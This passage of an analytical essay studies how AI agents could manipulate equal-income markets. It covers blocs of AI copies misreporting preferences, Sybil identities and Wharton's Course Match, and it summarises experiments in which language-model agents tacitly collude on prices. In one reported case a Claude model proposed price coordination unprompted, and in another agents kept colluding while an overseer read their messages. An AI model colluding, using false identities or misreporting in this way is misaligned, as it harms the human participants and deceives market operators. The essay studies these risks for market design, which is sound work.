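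Okuno and colleagues were partly responding to Shitovitz, whose theorem seems to show that two large traders of the same kind are harmless. The theorem concerns the core, the set of divisions of goods that no group can improve on by breaking away and trading only among its members. HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* explains it with Shitovitz's example of a hundred-room hotel and a three-room hotel of the same quality. If the large hotel charges more, the small one can drop its three guests and offer their rooms to three of the large hotel's guests for slightly less than they are paying. Under the rules of the core, this possibility rules out the higher price. In practice, the large hotel could take in the three displaced guests and go on charging as before. Okuno and colleagues saw such results as a reason to doubt that the core describes oligopoly well, rather than as a reason to stop worrying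 about large traders.

These models also require a bloc to behave like one trader. Jean Gabszewicz and Jacques Drèze suggested in 1971 that a large trader could be seen as a syndicate whose members leave all decisions to a representative. According to HET Website, Werner Hildenbrand objected that every member would then need to have the same preferences and the same goods, and receive the same bundle. Few human syndicates meet these conditions, but copies of one AI with equal incomes come much closer.

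The example fits less well when one model bids for many different people. If one of its users has the same tastes as the human in the example, a lie that makes good 2 expensive hurts that user too. The model would have to harm some users to help others, or limit the bloc to users who want similar things.

### When combining hurts the members

Robert Aumann argued in *Disadvantageous monopolies* (1973) that a group can lose by acting together, even though it could always do what its members would have done separately. Shitovitz had asked whether a single large trader always does at least as well in the core as in the competitive division that is worst for it. According to *Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box* (Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2023), Aumann gave three examples in which the trader does worse.

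This happens because members of a combined group can no longer join a breakaway individually, as Cave (1980) explains in *Losses Due to Merger*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. Either all of them take part or none do. Fewer breakaways are possible, so the core contains more divisions, and some of the new ones may be worse for the members than any it contained before.

Aumann found his examples counterintuitive. In the classical theory, a monopolist sets prices to suit itself and small traders take them as given. He took the examples to mean that the core fails to capture this power. *Advantageous monopolies* (1977) narrowed the problem. With one large trader and only one type of small trader, every core division gives the large trader at least as much as some competitive division does, if the small traders are all treated equally or share the same homogeneous preferences.

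Busetto and colleagues confirm the classical view in a market where one large trader holds all of one good and many small traders hold the other. The large trader chooses how much to offer, and the small traders take the resulting price as given. The large trader is never worse off than under competition, and no small trader is better off. A bloc in an equal-income market whose other participants are honest also can't lose by being able to coordinate, because it can have every copy report truthfully and get the honest outcome.

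Participants who coordinate can end up worse off if others respond to it. Cave describes a three-player game in which the first two players get $2 each when they act separately. If they combine, one pair of moves could earn them $6 in total, and they can't credibly refuse to play it. The third player expects this and switches to a reply that leaves the first two with nothing.

The human in the nine-copy market can retaliate with the same report as against a single AI. If the nine copies report (3, 10) and the human, expecting this, reports (3.1, 10), the human's whole income goes to good 1. The human loses no utility, because at these prices an income of 10 buys a utility of 1.30 whichever good it is spent on. But the copies lose 43% of good 1, and their total utility falls to 8.67, below the 11.70 they would have got by reporting honestly.

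If the copies had been honest, the human couldn't have hurt them, because at honest prices every bundle that costs 10 is worth 1.30 to a copy. Lying therefore exposes the bloc to retaliation. The copies can reduce this risk by reporting (5, 10) instead, and they still get 12.55, nearly the maximum. The human then gets 1.50 and would fall to 0.90 by retaliating. If there were a thousand humans instead of one, they would have to coordinate their retaliation for the bloc to notice.

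Combining can also reduce a group's share, because its members then count as one party in the bargaining. In another of Cave's examples, three people must agree on how to divide $1 or get nothing. The standard bargaining solution, proposed by John Nash, gives each a third. If two of them bargain as one party, that party gets half, so each of the two gets a quarter. Cave proves that when money is divided this way, any merger that doesn't include everyone reduces its members' combined share. Nine copies dividing a dollar with one human would get 90 cents in total if they bargained separately, but 50 cents as one party.

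Participants in an equal-income market receive their incomes before anyone reports, so the copies lose no income by coordinating. They can have the advantages of a single decision-maker and still spend nine participants' incomes, unless a rule merges them into one participant.

### Why cartels break up, and why copies might not

A cartel earns the most when its members hold back together, but each member can usually do better by cheating while the others hold back. Outsiders can also benefit from a cartel without sharing its costs.

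Both problems affect the nine copies if each wants goods for itself. Suppose eight of them report (3, 10) as agreed and the ninth secretly reports the truth. Prices don't change, because the eight and the human have enough money to hold them where they are. The ninth copy spends its 10 on good 1 at the low price the bloc created and gets a utility of 4.33, instead of the 1.40 it would have had by keeping to the plan. The other eight fall to 1.03 each, less than they would have had from honest reports. Each of them would now also gain by reporting the truth, and so would each remaining copy after that, until prices return to their honest level.

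Secrecy isn't necessary either. Suppose some copies openly stay out of the bloc and report honestly, and the bloc reports whatever is best for its remaining members.

| Copies in the bloc | Price of good 1 | Each member | Each copy outside | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 76.9 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 4.33 |
| 6 | 76.0 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 4.16 |
| 7 | 72.1 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 3.58 |
| 8 | 64.6 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 2.83 |
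| 9 | 23.1 | 1.40 | – | 1.30 |

A bloc of five or fewer copies gains nothing by misreporting, because most of the saving from making good 1 slightly cheaper would go to the honest copies outside. In larger blocs, the copies outside still do better than the members. A copy that stays out of a bloc of eight gets 1.55 and would get only 1.40 by joining. Copies would also do worse by joining a bloc of six or seven. Self-interested copies would therefore tend to settle at a bloc of six, which lowers the human's utility by only about 4% compared with honest reporting.

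If the copies all care about the same total, for example because all their goods go to a common project, none has a reason to cheat. When one copy secretly reports the truth, it gains 2.93 and the other eight together lose 2.93. The nine have 12.61 in total either way, because the lie has the same effect on prices and the human gives up the same goods. No copy has a reason to stay outside the group either, since the total is highest when all nine take part.

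Real copies may not share a goal in this sense, because they might serve different users or have different instructions, and each might then want goods for its own task. Users who share a bidding model have the ordinary cartel problem, in which a member can gain by leaving, even if the model has no reason to leave. In the example, a user who left the bloc and reported honestly would more than triple their utility. But they would have to know that the bloc existed, and many users might never check how their agent bids.

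A shared goal does not guarantee coordination either. Copies that cannot communicate would still have to choose compatible reports independently, although this might be fairly easy for identical systems with identical information.

### False identities

An AI could draw several incomes without running real copies by registering under several names, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out that designers usually define fairness and incentive guarantees for each identity, and that this approach fails in digital systems where one party can create identities at negligible cost. The guarantee against envy is also defined for each identity.

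*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) models the incentive to add identities. Players share a reward R in proportion to how many identities each has. If a player has x identities and the others have y in total, the player gets Rx/(x + y), minus a cost c for each of its own identities. With a reward of 10, a cost of 0.1 and three other identities, one identity earns 2.4 and two earn 3.8. The player does best with 14, which earn about 6.8. If identities are free, adding another always increases the player's payoff. An equal-income market works like this when everyone has the same tastes, since each income then buys an equal share of the stock.

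The gain is smaller when a participant can only divide what it already has. In *Tight Incentive Analysis on Sybil Attacks to Market Equilibrium of Resource Exchange*, Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2022) study networks in which participants share a resource such as internet bandwidth with their neighbours. Each participant gives to its neighbours in proportion to what it received from them in the previous round, a rule that BitTorrent uses, and the process converges to a market equilibrium.

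An attacker in this system splits itself into several false participants, divides its resource among them and chooses which neighbours each one deals with. Cheng and colleagues prove that this can at most double what the attacker receives, and that no smaller limit holds for all networks. Cheng and Zhou (2019), in *An Improved Incentive Ratio of the Resource Sharing on Cycles*, had earlier shown that it can at most triple what the attacker receives in ring networks.

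*Truthfulness of a Network Resource-Sharing Protocol* proves that participants under the same sharing rule can't gain by misreporting their private information. A rule can therefore prevent gains from misreporting and still be vulnerable to false identities, so designers have to check for the two problems separately.

The limit of 2 does not apply to an equal-income market that pays every account. The attacker in Cheng and colleagues' model has the same total resource after splitting, whereas an AI with nine accounts has nine times the money. If the AI had to divide one income among the nine accounts, it would gain no purchasing power, because at ordinary prices splitting a purchase does not change its total cost.

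This is no longer true if large purchases cost more per unit. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) studies such prices as a way to reduce inequality and finds that they give participants a reason to split into several smaller buyers. Suppose a bundle's price is the square of its size. A bundle of size 4 then costs 16, but two bundles of size 2 cost 8 in total.

False identities can also spread. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (2009), which studies systems where participants pay one another in an artificial currency, finds that creating false identities is self-reinforcing, because honest participants lose more as others create more. The running example shows the same pattern. An honest human facing one honest AI gains nothing from a second account, since they already have all of good 2, but a second account would raise their utility from 4.33 to 7.88 if they faced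 nine honest copies.

*Manipulating Scrip Systems* suggests that making new identities moderately hard to create can deter this, for example by requiring newcomers to solve a computational puzzle or by tying accounts to credit cards. A puzzle might work poorly against an AI with more computing power than the humans it competes with. It would also do nothing about copies that the market has deliberately admitted as separate participants.

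## Whether AI agents coordinate in markets

A bloc of AI copies has price power only if the copies act together. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents do this without instructions to, mostly by letting language models set prices for rival firms and checking whether prices rise above the competitive level. At least three things can produce that result:

- The agents make an explicit agreement, through messages or promises, and keep it.
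- Each agent holds back because it has learned that its rivals retaliate. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it needs repeated rounds in which agents can see the effects of what the others did.
- Copies of one model make the same choice because they reason alike, without responding to one another.

Blocking messages between agents prevents only explicit agreement. Dividing the goods only once leaves no time for retaliation, but neither measure stops copies of the same agent from making the same choices.

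### Sellers that avoid price wars

Many later experiments build on one in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which two copies of GPT-4 set prices for two firms with similar products over 300 rounds. Each copy saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit. It could leave notes for its next round but could not message its rival. Both copies had instructions to maximize long-run profit, which didn't mention collusion.

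Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each of two wordings of the instructions. Both wordings led to prices above the Nash equilibrium of a single round, which is the competitive level in these studies. Prices were lower with the wording that included a note that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. With the other wording, profits came close to what a monopolist who owned both firms would earn.

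Models newer than GPT-4 behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The firms captured about 43% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. To test whether this concern could affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds. Both findings suggest learned restraint, since the agents responded to one another but had no way to make an agreement.

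Sellers can also avoid competing by leaving each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms choose how much of two goods to produce in each of 50 rounds. In the main setting, each firm could make a different one of the goods for 40 per unit and the other for 50. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, the lower-cost firm would supply about 64% of each good. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one good, and consumers' gains from buying fell to 73% of the equilibrium level.

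Lin and colleagues tested six models, each paired with itself, and many of them divided the market. Cost differences probably don't explain this, because GPT-4.1 also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50. A firm that had left a market never came back, although it could have made a short-term profit by returning.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which such restraint breaks down. They used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and told most of the sellers to maximise long-term profit.

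| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with the present | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

In the experiment, lasting collusion never emerged among five sellers. If the same holds for buyers, independent agents in an equal-income market with hundreds of participants would be unlikely to learn to collude. The result is weaker evidence about copies of an agent that share a goal, because they have no reason to undercut one another.

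### Messages and promises

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers that could message one another with sellers that could not. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade happens when a buyer's bid meets a seller's asking price. Five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100 and five sellers valued it at $80, so the competitive price was $90. GPT-4.1 played all ten traders in ten sessions of 30 rounds under each condition.

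Sellers with a message channel tried to coordinate more often and asked for higher prices. Their average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 for sellers without one, although the margins of error overlap. But they earned less in total, $451 against $613, presumably because their higher asking prices led to fewer trades.

Pressure from management had a larger effect on prices. The average trade price rose to $96.26 when the instructions included a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers that didn't keep up their profit margins. It fell to $86.24 when the instructions instead warned that an overseer was reading the messages. With both the threat and the warning, it was $96.16, so the warning made almost no difference when sellers were also threatened.

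A more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed common prices to rival agents unprompted while running a simulated vending business in Vending-Bench. It later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) relays this from a report by the testing company Andon Labs. The case shows that a model can propose an explicit cartel on its own, but one report doesn't establish how often that happens.

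Agents also make deals when no one has assigned them a role in a market. In *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), groups of six GPT or DeepSeek agents spent 25 simulated days solving computer-security tasks to earn the energy they needed to keep running. They could talk, vote and give energy away, and their instructions prescribed no economic strategy.

In the 12 main simulations of the 24, agents made 86 transfers, including loans. In the six of these where an elected agent assigned the work, candidates and officeholders made ten promises of access to work, and Zhang and Shang counted four as fulfilled. Agents traded votes for access three times. Agents make explicit deals without being told to, but these deals may be too unreliable to hold a bloc together.

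### Copies of one model and mixtures of models

If sellers collude mainly because they are copies of the same model, mixing different models should stop them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in markets of four firms that couldn't communicate, using the cheapest model from each of four providers at its lowest reasoning setting. It tested 11 combinations, ranging from four copies of one model to one firm per model, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds.

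Four copies of Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, four copies of Gemini 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. The GPT copies captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. As a group, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets of copies. Only the mixed market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average market of copies. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive than the corresponding single-model markets.

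*Institutional AI* (2026) reports a similar result in a version of Lin and colleagues' market. According to Lee, pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of copies. An instruction not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but external enforcement did. Tacit collusion therefore seems to depend less on whether the models are copies than on how readily each one keeps its price high.

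Copies of the same AI model make somewhat similar choices even without contact. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from 19 developers bid in auctions, each under three different sets of instructions. They removed the part of each bid that publicly visible features of the order could explain, then measured the correlation between the remainders. It was 0.053 between two deployments of the same model and 0.0001 between different models.

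This effect is small, and it was indistinguishable from zero when Xu and colleagues raised the models' temperature to 1, which makes their output more random. Fish and colleagues ran their GPT-4 sellers at that temperature, so correlated noise is unlikely to explain the high prices in their experiment.

But the measure leaves out most of what would matter in an equal-income market. Copies would also react similarly to information they share, such as the humans' tastes, and Xu and colleagues deliberately removed these shared reactions from the measure. When they removed the influence of only two of the six visible features, the correlation between deployments of the same model rose to 0.110, compared with 0.023 between different models.

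High prices can also arise without coordination. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), some markets with high prices showed signs of tacit collusion, such as punishment of rivals that cut their prices. Another showed no such signs, and its prices were probably high because the limits of the electricity network give some sellers market power. Agents may also fail to find the competitive price. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic double-auction experiments with language models in place of people. They found that prices approached equilibrium more slowly than in human markets or not at all.

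### Agents of unequal ability

Tomašev and colleagues cite the earlier finding that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, but the clearest figures on the size of such an advantage come from pricing rather than bargaining. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) matched a language model against four standard learning algorithms in a market where the seller with the lower price gets all the customers. The model revised its strategy only once every 25 rounds. Over 2,000 rounds, with ten runs against each algorithm, it still earned 71% to 72% of all profit, or about two and a half times as much as its rival.

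It did this by finding profitable prices just below those of rivals that were still experimenting. The advantage depended on how fast the rival learned. One algorithm used its rival's prices to work out what every alternative would have earned, and it took 71% of the profit from a language model over 300 rounds. General ability may therefore matter less than quick adaptation and good information.

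Bichler and colleagues also found that language models kept prices high when they saw their rivals' prices round by round. Hiding those prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, lowered prices more than any other single change. An operator of an equal-income market could similarly withhold individual reports, although an AI could still try to predict them.

The participant that keeps prices high may not be the one that earns the most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices, and DeepSeek and Claude both earned more by pricing slightly below it. Instructions, as well as ability, can affect who earns more. When Fish and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4 different instructions, the copy whose instructions included a hint about undercutting set lower prices and earned more.

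None of these figures predicts how much a user with a weaker agent would lose in an equal-income market. Such a market has no sellers, so no seller can take all the customers. When goods are substitutes, even a perfect manipulator can at most double its utility, and a weaker agent that reports its user's tastes truthfully still gets at least the value of an equal split.

### From sellers to buyers with fixed budgets

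AI buyers can also keep their bids below the competitive level. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, with 12 runs for each of two versions of the instructions. When the instructions emphasised that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value. When they emphasised that higher bids win more often, the average was 0.6%, close to the zero profit expected under competition.

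The experiment closest in form to an equal-income market is in Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. Agents running on Gemini Pro bid for one divisible resource, and each received a share proportional to its bid, which is the trading-post rule for a single good. When two agents each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 in the Nash equilibrium. Each gets half the resource, worth 1, and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half, but their profits rise to 0.9 each.

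Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit settled at the Nash equilibrium. In another version, agents were told that lowering bids together saves money and were advised to signal that they were willing to do so. They then cut their bids and came close to the best joint outcome in three trials of ten rounds each. This shows that agents can carry out a suggested scheme, which is weaker evidence of coordination than if they had devised one themselves.

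This scheme would be pointless in an equal-income market, where money has no use except to buy the goods on offer. If everyone halved their bids, each would get the same goods as before and have no use for the money saved. A bloc can gain only by moving its spending between goods so that outsiders get less. Agents could not gain this way in any of the pricing or auction experiments.

Some evidence suggests that similar buyers do not automatically form a bloc even when they could gain from one. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), language models both bought and sold electricity at a common clearing price. The sellers saw past prices and kept asking for more. Each buyer kept its bid high to avoid missing a trade, which would have meant paying the utility 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the buyers' share of the gains shrank. They might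 have held the price down by acting together.

In an equal-income market, participants report their preferences to a central operator. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines whether language models report truthfully under rules that assign participants to places according to the rankings they submit. The models misreported extensively under the Boston mechanism, which can reward false rankings. Strategy-proof rules, under which misreporting never helps, worked even better with models than with people. An equal-income market isn't strategy-proof, so language models could be expected to misreport there too, although the study concerns individual misreporting and provides little evidence about joint misreporting.

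### A direct test

A direct test would have language models play the misreporting game that Adsul and colleagues analysed, with several buyers instead of two. Each agent would receive an equal budget and its own private values for a few divisible goods, then report values to an operator that computes the clearing prices. Some participants would be required to report honestly, so the experimenter could measure what they lose. No published experiment appears to have done this.

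*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) contains the closest design, which it describes as "ready to execute". Two agents with opposite tastes would divide two goods, with 100 units of each. An even split of both would achieve only 75% of the greatest possible total value. But the agents would bargain directly, without budgets, clearing prices or an honest bystander.

The market with nine AI copies and one honest human would suit the purpose, because its outcomes are already known. The human gets a utility of 4.33 if the copies are honest and 1.30 if they all claim to share the human's tastes. The experimenter could separate the three causes by adding one possibility at a time:

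1. In a single round without messages, the copies can neither agree nor retaliate, so a shared lie must come from similar reasoning. Repeating the round with nine different models would show whether the lie depends on their being copies.
2. With many rounds and published reports, the copies could also learn restraint.
3. With messages, they could make an explicit agreement.

The first step may matter most. A copy that lies alone in this market loses nothing, and the lie that harms the human most is also the best lie for a single AI facing a single human. If nine copies each solved that simpler case and told the same lie here, they would cut the human's utility by 70% without intending to act together.

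The later steps would test whether the copies keep telling the shared lie when one of them could gain by abandoning it. The experimenter could tell each copy in some groups to maximise its own utility and each copy in other groups to maximise the group's total, then compare how long the lie lasts.

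## Knowing what others will demand

The lie that could make the human lose 70% works only because it fits the human's tastes. Copies that misjudged those tastes could be worse off than if they had been honest. A participant's power over prices therefore depends on what it knows about the others' demands as well as how much of the money it controls.

### A profitable lie needs a forecast

In the running example, the AI values the goods at (10, 3) and has so far known the human's values. Suppose instead that it considers three possibilities for the human's values. The table shows the AI's true utility from an honest report and from two lies.

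| AI's report | Human values (3, 10) | Human values (5, 10) | Human values (10, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3), honest | 10 | 10 | 6.5 |
| (5.1, 10), a cautious lie | 10.735 | 10.735 | 3 |
| (3.1, 10), a bold lie | 11.035 | 2.25 | 3 |

The bold lie gives the AI the most utility if the human's values are (3, 10). If they are (5, 10), that lie is too bold, and the AI gets only good 2 and loses more than three-quarters of its utility. Both lies fail if the human shares the AI's taste for good 1, because the AI then gives up good 1 entirely.

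An AI that thinks (3, 10) and (10, 3) are equally likely does best by telling the truth. It would have to be about 77% sure of (3, 10) before the bold lie became the better choice. If the two possibilities are instead (3, 10) and (5, 10), it would have to be about 97% sure of (3, 10) to prefer the bold lie to the cautious one.

Even a rough forecast can help an AI a lot. If it knows only that the human values good 2 at least twice as much as good 1, it can safely tell the cautious lie and get 70% of the largest possible gain.

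### Strategy-proofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, propose a standard of honesty that accounts for this kind of ignorance. A rule is strategy-proof in the large if honest reporting is nearly the best choice for a small participant who is uncertain what the others will report. More exactly, suppose the others' reports are drawn independently from a probability distribution that gives every possible report some chance. For any such distribution and any ε > 0, there must be a market size beyond which no misreport raises a participant's expected utility by more than ε. This requirement is weaker than ordinary strategy-proofness.

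A rule that leaves nobody envious meets the weaker standard. In a large market, someone who misreports their preferences gets roughly what a person who truly had the reported preferences would get, and nobody prefers that person's bundle to their own. The argument is only approximate because the false report may change prices, but uncertainty about what others will demand makes this effect hard to exploit.

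Suppose a course has 500 places and 1,000 other students each independently want one with probability 1/2. The course is free if at most 500 students want it and has a positive price otherwise. One more student's report can change whether the course is free only if exactly 500 of the others want a place, which has a probability of about 2.5%. With a million other students and 500,000 places, the probability is about 0.08%. A student who can't see the others' reports would therefore almost never gain by lying.

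An AI that can see the other students' reports can misreport only on the rare occasions when doing so helps, and be honest the rest of the time. Imperfect predictions help too. If the AI predicts each student's choice with 99% accuracy and expects 500 of them to want the course, it has about a 13% chance of getting the total exactly right.

| Premise | Does it hold for an AI that predicts or observes reports? |
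|---|---|
| The participant is small and acts alone | Yes for one AI with one income, no for a large bloc |
| It knows the probabilities of the others' reports but not the reports themselves | No |
| The others' reports are independent draws from one distribution | Not if many participants are copies or use the same model |
| Every possible taste has some chance of occurring among the others | Perhaps not, if the AI wants things no human wants |
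| Participants far outnumber the possible reports | Rarely, and the same is true for humans |

The second premise is less restrictive than it may look, because the standard covers participants who know the exact probabilities. It therefore still applies to an AI with better statistics than everyone else, but not to one that can predict what particular people will report. Even when all the premises hold, honesty is only nearly best, and an AI that finds lying effortless might still lie for small gains.

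### Course allocation at Wharton

The main practical test is Course Match, the Wharton School's version of Budish's approximate equal-income market. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the system's first two semesters, each with about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses. Students rate each course from 0 to 100 and can adjust the value of any pair of courses they particularly want or don't want to take together. A computer looks for prices at which each student can receive the best timetable they can afford.

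Exactly equal budgets could make this impossible, for the same reason that no price could settle which of two equally rich survivors gets the island's only boat. Course Match therefore varies the budgets slightly, giving second-year students 5,000 tokens plus a random bonus of up to about 80, or 1.6%. First-year students receive less, so incomes are nearly equal only within each group.

Unequal budgets don't guarantee exact clearing, because students buy whole timetables. A small rise in one price can make a student drop that course and rearrange several others, so demand for many courses can change abruptly at once. Budish's limit on the clearing error is √(kM/2), where M is the number of courses and k is the most courses one student can take. With 300 courses and a maximum of eight per student, the limit would allow an error of two places in every course.

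Because Wharton's rooms hold a limited number of students, a second stage raises prices until no course is over its maximum. A third stage then lets students, in turn, spend up to 10% more than their budgets on places that are still empty. In spring 2014, the places left empty in courses with a positive price made up only 0.07% of the value of all places. Access to popular courses also became more equal. The share of second-year students with no place in any of the 20 most expensive autumn courses fell from 32% under Wharton's previous auction to 13% a year later under Course Match.

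Budish and colleagues write that students don't need to think about what others will do, because no student can affect prices in a large market. But in spring 2014, 199 courses had a positive price, and all but 18 of them had filled at least to their target. When a course is exactly full, one more student who wants it and can afford it is enough to push demand above the target. So a student who could see the whole market could have tried to move many prices.

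### A search for profitable lies

In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested whether students could gain in practice by misreporting their preferences. They point out that the large-market theorem barely applies to a real school, because students would have to far outnumber the possible reports. Choosing five courses from 50 gives about 2.1 million possible timetables, and a full report ranks all of them.

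Their search depended on a much faster way of finding prices. The new algorithm repeatedly raises the prices of courses with too much demand and lowers those of courses with too little. At each step it also adjusts students' budgets by tiny amounts to make demand fit the number of places. All budgets stay between 1 and 1.04. The algorithm cleared the market exactly in every real case they tried, so Wharton's second and third stages were unnecessary.

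Adjusting budgets after students have reported creates the risk that a student's report will influence their own budget. One version of the algorithm had no safeguard against this. Another ranked the students randomly and allowed nobody to envy a student ranked lower. Azevedo and Budish had shown that this condition is enough for strategy-proofness in the large.

The search treated each student's submitted report as the truth and looked for a better one:

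1. It raised or lowered the weight on one course at a time, by factors ranging from 2 to 16,000.
2. It ran the market five times for each change, with new random budgets, and kept the change that helped the student most.
3. It repeated this from the new report until no further change helped.

Five runs are too few to tell a real gain from luck, so each apparent success had to hold up over as many as 200 further runs and pass two tests of statistical significance.

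Budish and colleagues gave the simulated student two levels of knowledge. In the first, the student knew every other student's report and was uncertain only about the random budgets, like an AI that can observe or perfectly predict the reports. In the second, the search drew the other students at random from the school's actual population, so the student knew what kinds of people were in the market but not exactly who they were.

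They tested three business schools, one with about 150 students and two with about 500. Students could gain by misreporting in the equal-income market at only one of them, an Ivy League school with about 500 students. The table shows how many students there could gain and their average gain in utility.

| Rule | Student knows every report | Student knows only the population |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-income market, no limit on envy | 21 students, 13.5% | 20 students, 7.4% |
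| Equal-income market, no envy of lower-ranked students | 15 students, 8.5% | 11 students, 4.7% |
| Equal-income market, stricter limit on envy | 1 student, 0.02% | None |
| Harvard's draft, in which students take turns to choose | 107 students, 23.5% | 117 students, 20.7% |

Knowing the actual reports nearly doubled the average gain in the first two rows, though the margins of error are wide. It had less effect on how many students could gain. At the other two schools, the search found at most one student who could gain under any version of the equal-income market, and that gain was below 1%. It found between 63 and 87 such students under the Harvard draft, which economists already knew to be manipulable.

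Budish and colleagues are unsure why the schools differed. The Ivy League school had two courses so popular that their prices exceeded some students' whole budgets.

### What the lies looked like

They simplified some of the successful misreports into small examples to understand them. In one, Alice and Bob both want the last place in a computer science course, which is the only course Bob wants. An economics course is cheap but full.

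Bob falsely reports economics as his second choice. If he failed to get the computer science place, he would now buy a place in economics, which would then have one student too many. The algorithm avoids this by adjusting the budgets so that Bob gets computer science, even if Alice started with more money. The lie is risky if economics has a place to fill, because the algorithm may then assign Bob to it. He can reduce this risk by choosing a course whose past prices have been consistently low.

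The limit on envy made a different lie possible. Suppose Alice also wants to do independent research, which is free and has unlimited places. This time, economics really is Bob's second choice. The algorithm again gives Bob the computer science place to keep him out of economics. Alice gets only her research, but she doesn't envy Bob, because she prefers research alone to computer science alone.

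If Alice claims to like research less than computer science, she appears to envy Bob. Whenever she ranks above him in the random order, the algorithm can no longer favour him, so her chance of the place improves. She still gets research, since it is free. The lie can't hurt her, and she only needs to predict that research places will be free, as they always are.

To remove the incentive for this lie, Budish and colleagues made the definition of envy stricter. Alice now envies Bob if she would prefer any combination of his courses and the free courses to her own timetable. She would prefer computer science with research to research alone, so the rule protects her when she is honest. This change eliminated almost all the profitable misreports.

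The evidence is encouraging for students but weaker for a capable AI. The search changed one weight at a time and judged each change on only five runs, so it could easily miss subtler lies. It also looked only for gains to individuals, not to blocs. Budish and Othman are founding directors of Cognomos, the company that supplied the data and sells a version of the new algorithm.

They also suspect that a market with purely random budgets is open to some manipulation, but they could not test this because the older algorithm was too slow to run often enough.

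### Difficulty as a safeguard

Chen and colleagues expect the effort of finding a good lie to keep most people honest. *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* (Li and Tang, 2024) makes a similar argument about advertisers who divide their budgets among online platforms. An advertiser can get at least half of its maximum achievable utility by following a simple rule: spend on each platform in proportion to the value it got there in the previous round.

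It is difficult for an advertiser to do better than the simple rule, because doing so takes information about the rest of the market that is hard to obtain. The problem is also non-convex, so a series of small improvements may end at a strategy that is not the best. Li and Tang conclude that advertisers have good reason to follow the rule. The platforms need less information and face an easier calculation, so Li and Tang expect them to manipulate the market.

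But a manipulator needs only a lie that beats honesty, not the best one. The search in the course data worked by small improvements and used no theory of which lies would work. It found the lie about research places, which Budish and colleagues had failed to predict in more than a year of studying their own algorithm. Once someone has found such a lie, a student can use it without calculating anything.

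Computing the prices is also hard in theory. For course allocation, the problem is PPAD-complete, which means that researchers know of no method that solves every case quickly. But the operator has to solve the same problem. If it can find prices for a real market, a manipulator with the same software and a good forecast of the reports can compute how a lie would change the prices.

The protection therefore depends on how many times a manipulator can run the market. The main Wharton calculation for spring 2014 took 48 hours on seven servers and solved 4.5 billion small optimisation problems. With 344 courses, one step of the later search would need 3,440 runs, or nearly 19 years on those servers. The new algorithm lets operators clear the market exactly, but it also makes lies much faster to test. It solves even the largest real cases in under an hour on a laptop, so a thousand laptops could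 finish the same step in less than four hours.

### Foresight compared with size

The market with nine AI copies and one human lets us separate the effects of foresight and size. In the table, the bloc without foresight thinks the human is equally likely to have values (3, 10) or (10, 3). The last column gives the human's utility when the true values are (3, 10).

| Who misreports | What it knows | Best gain | Human's utility |
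|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 4.33 |
| One copy | Every report | None | 4.33 |
| All nine copies | Not which good the human prefers | 0.9% on average | 2.82 |
| All nine copies | The human's values | 7.8% | 1.30 |

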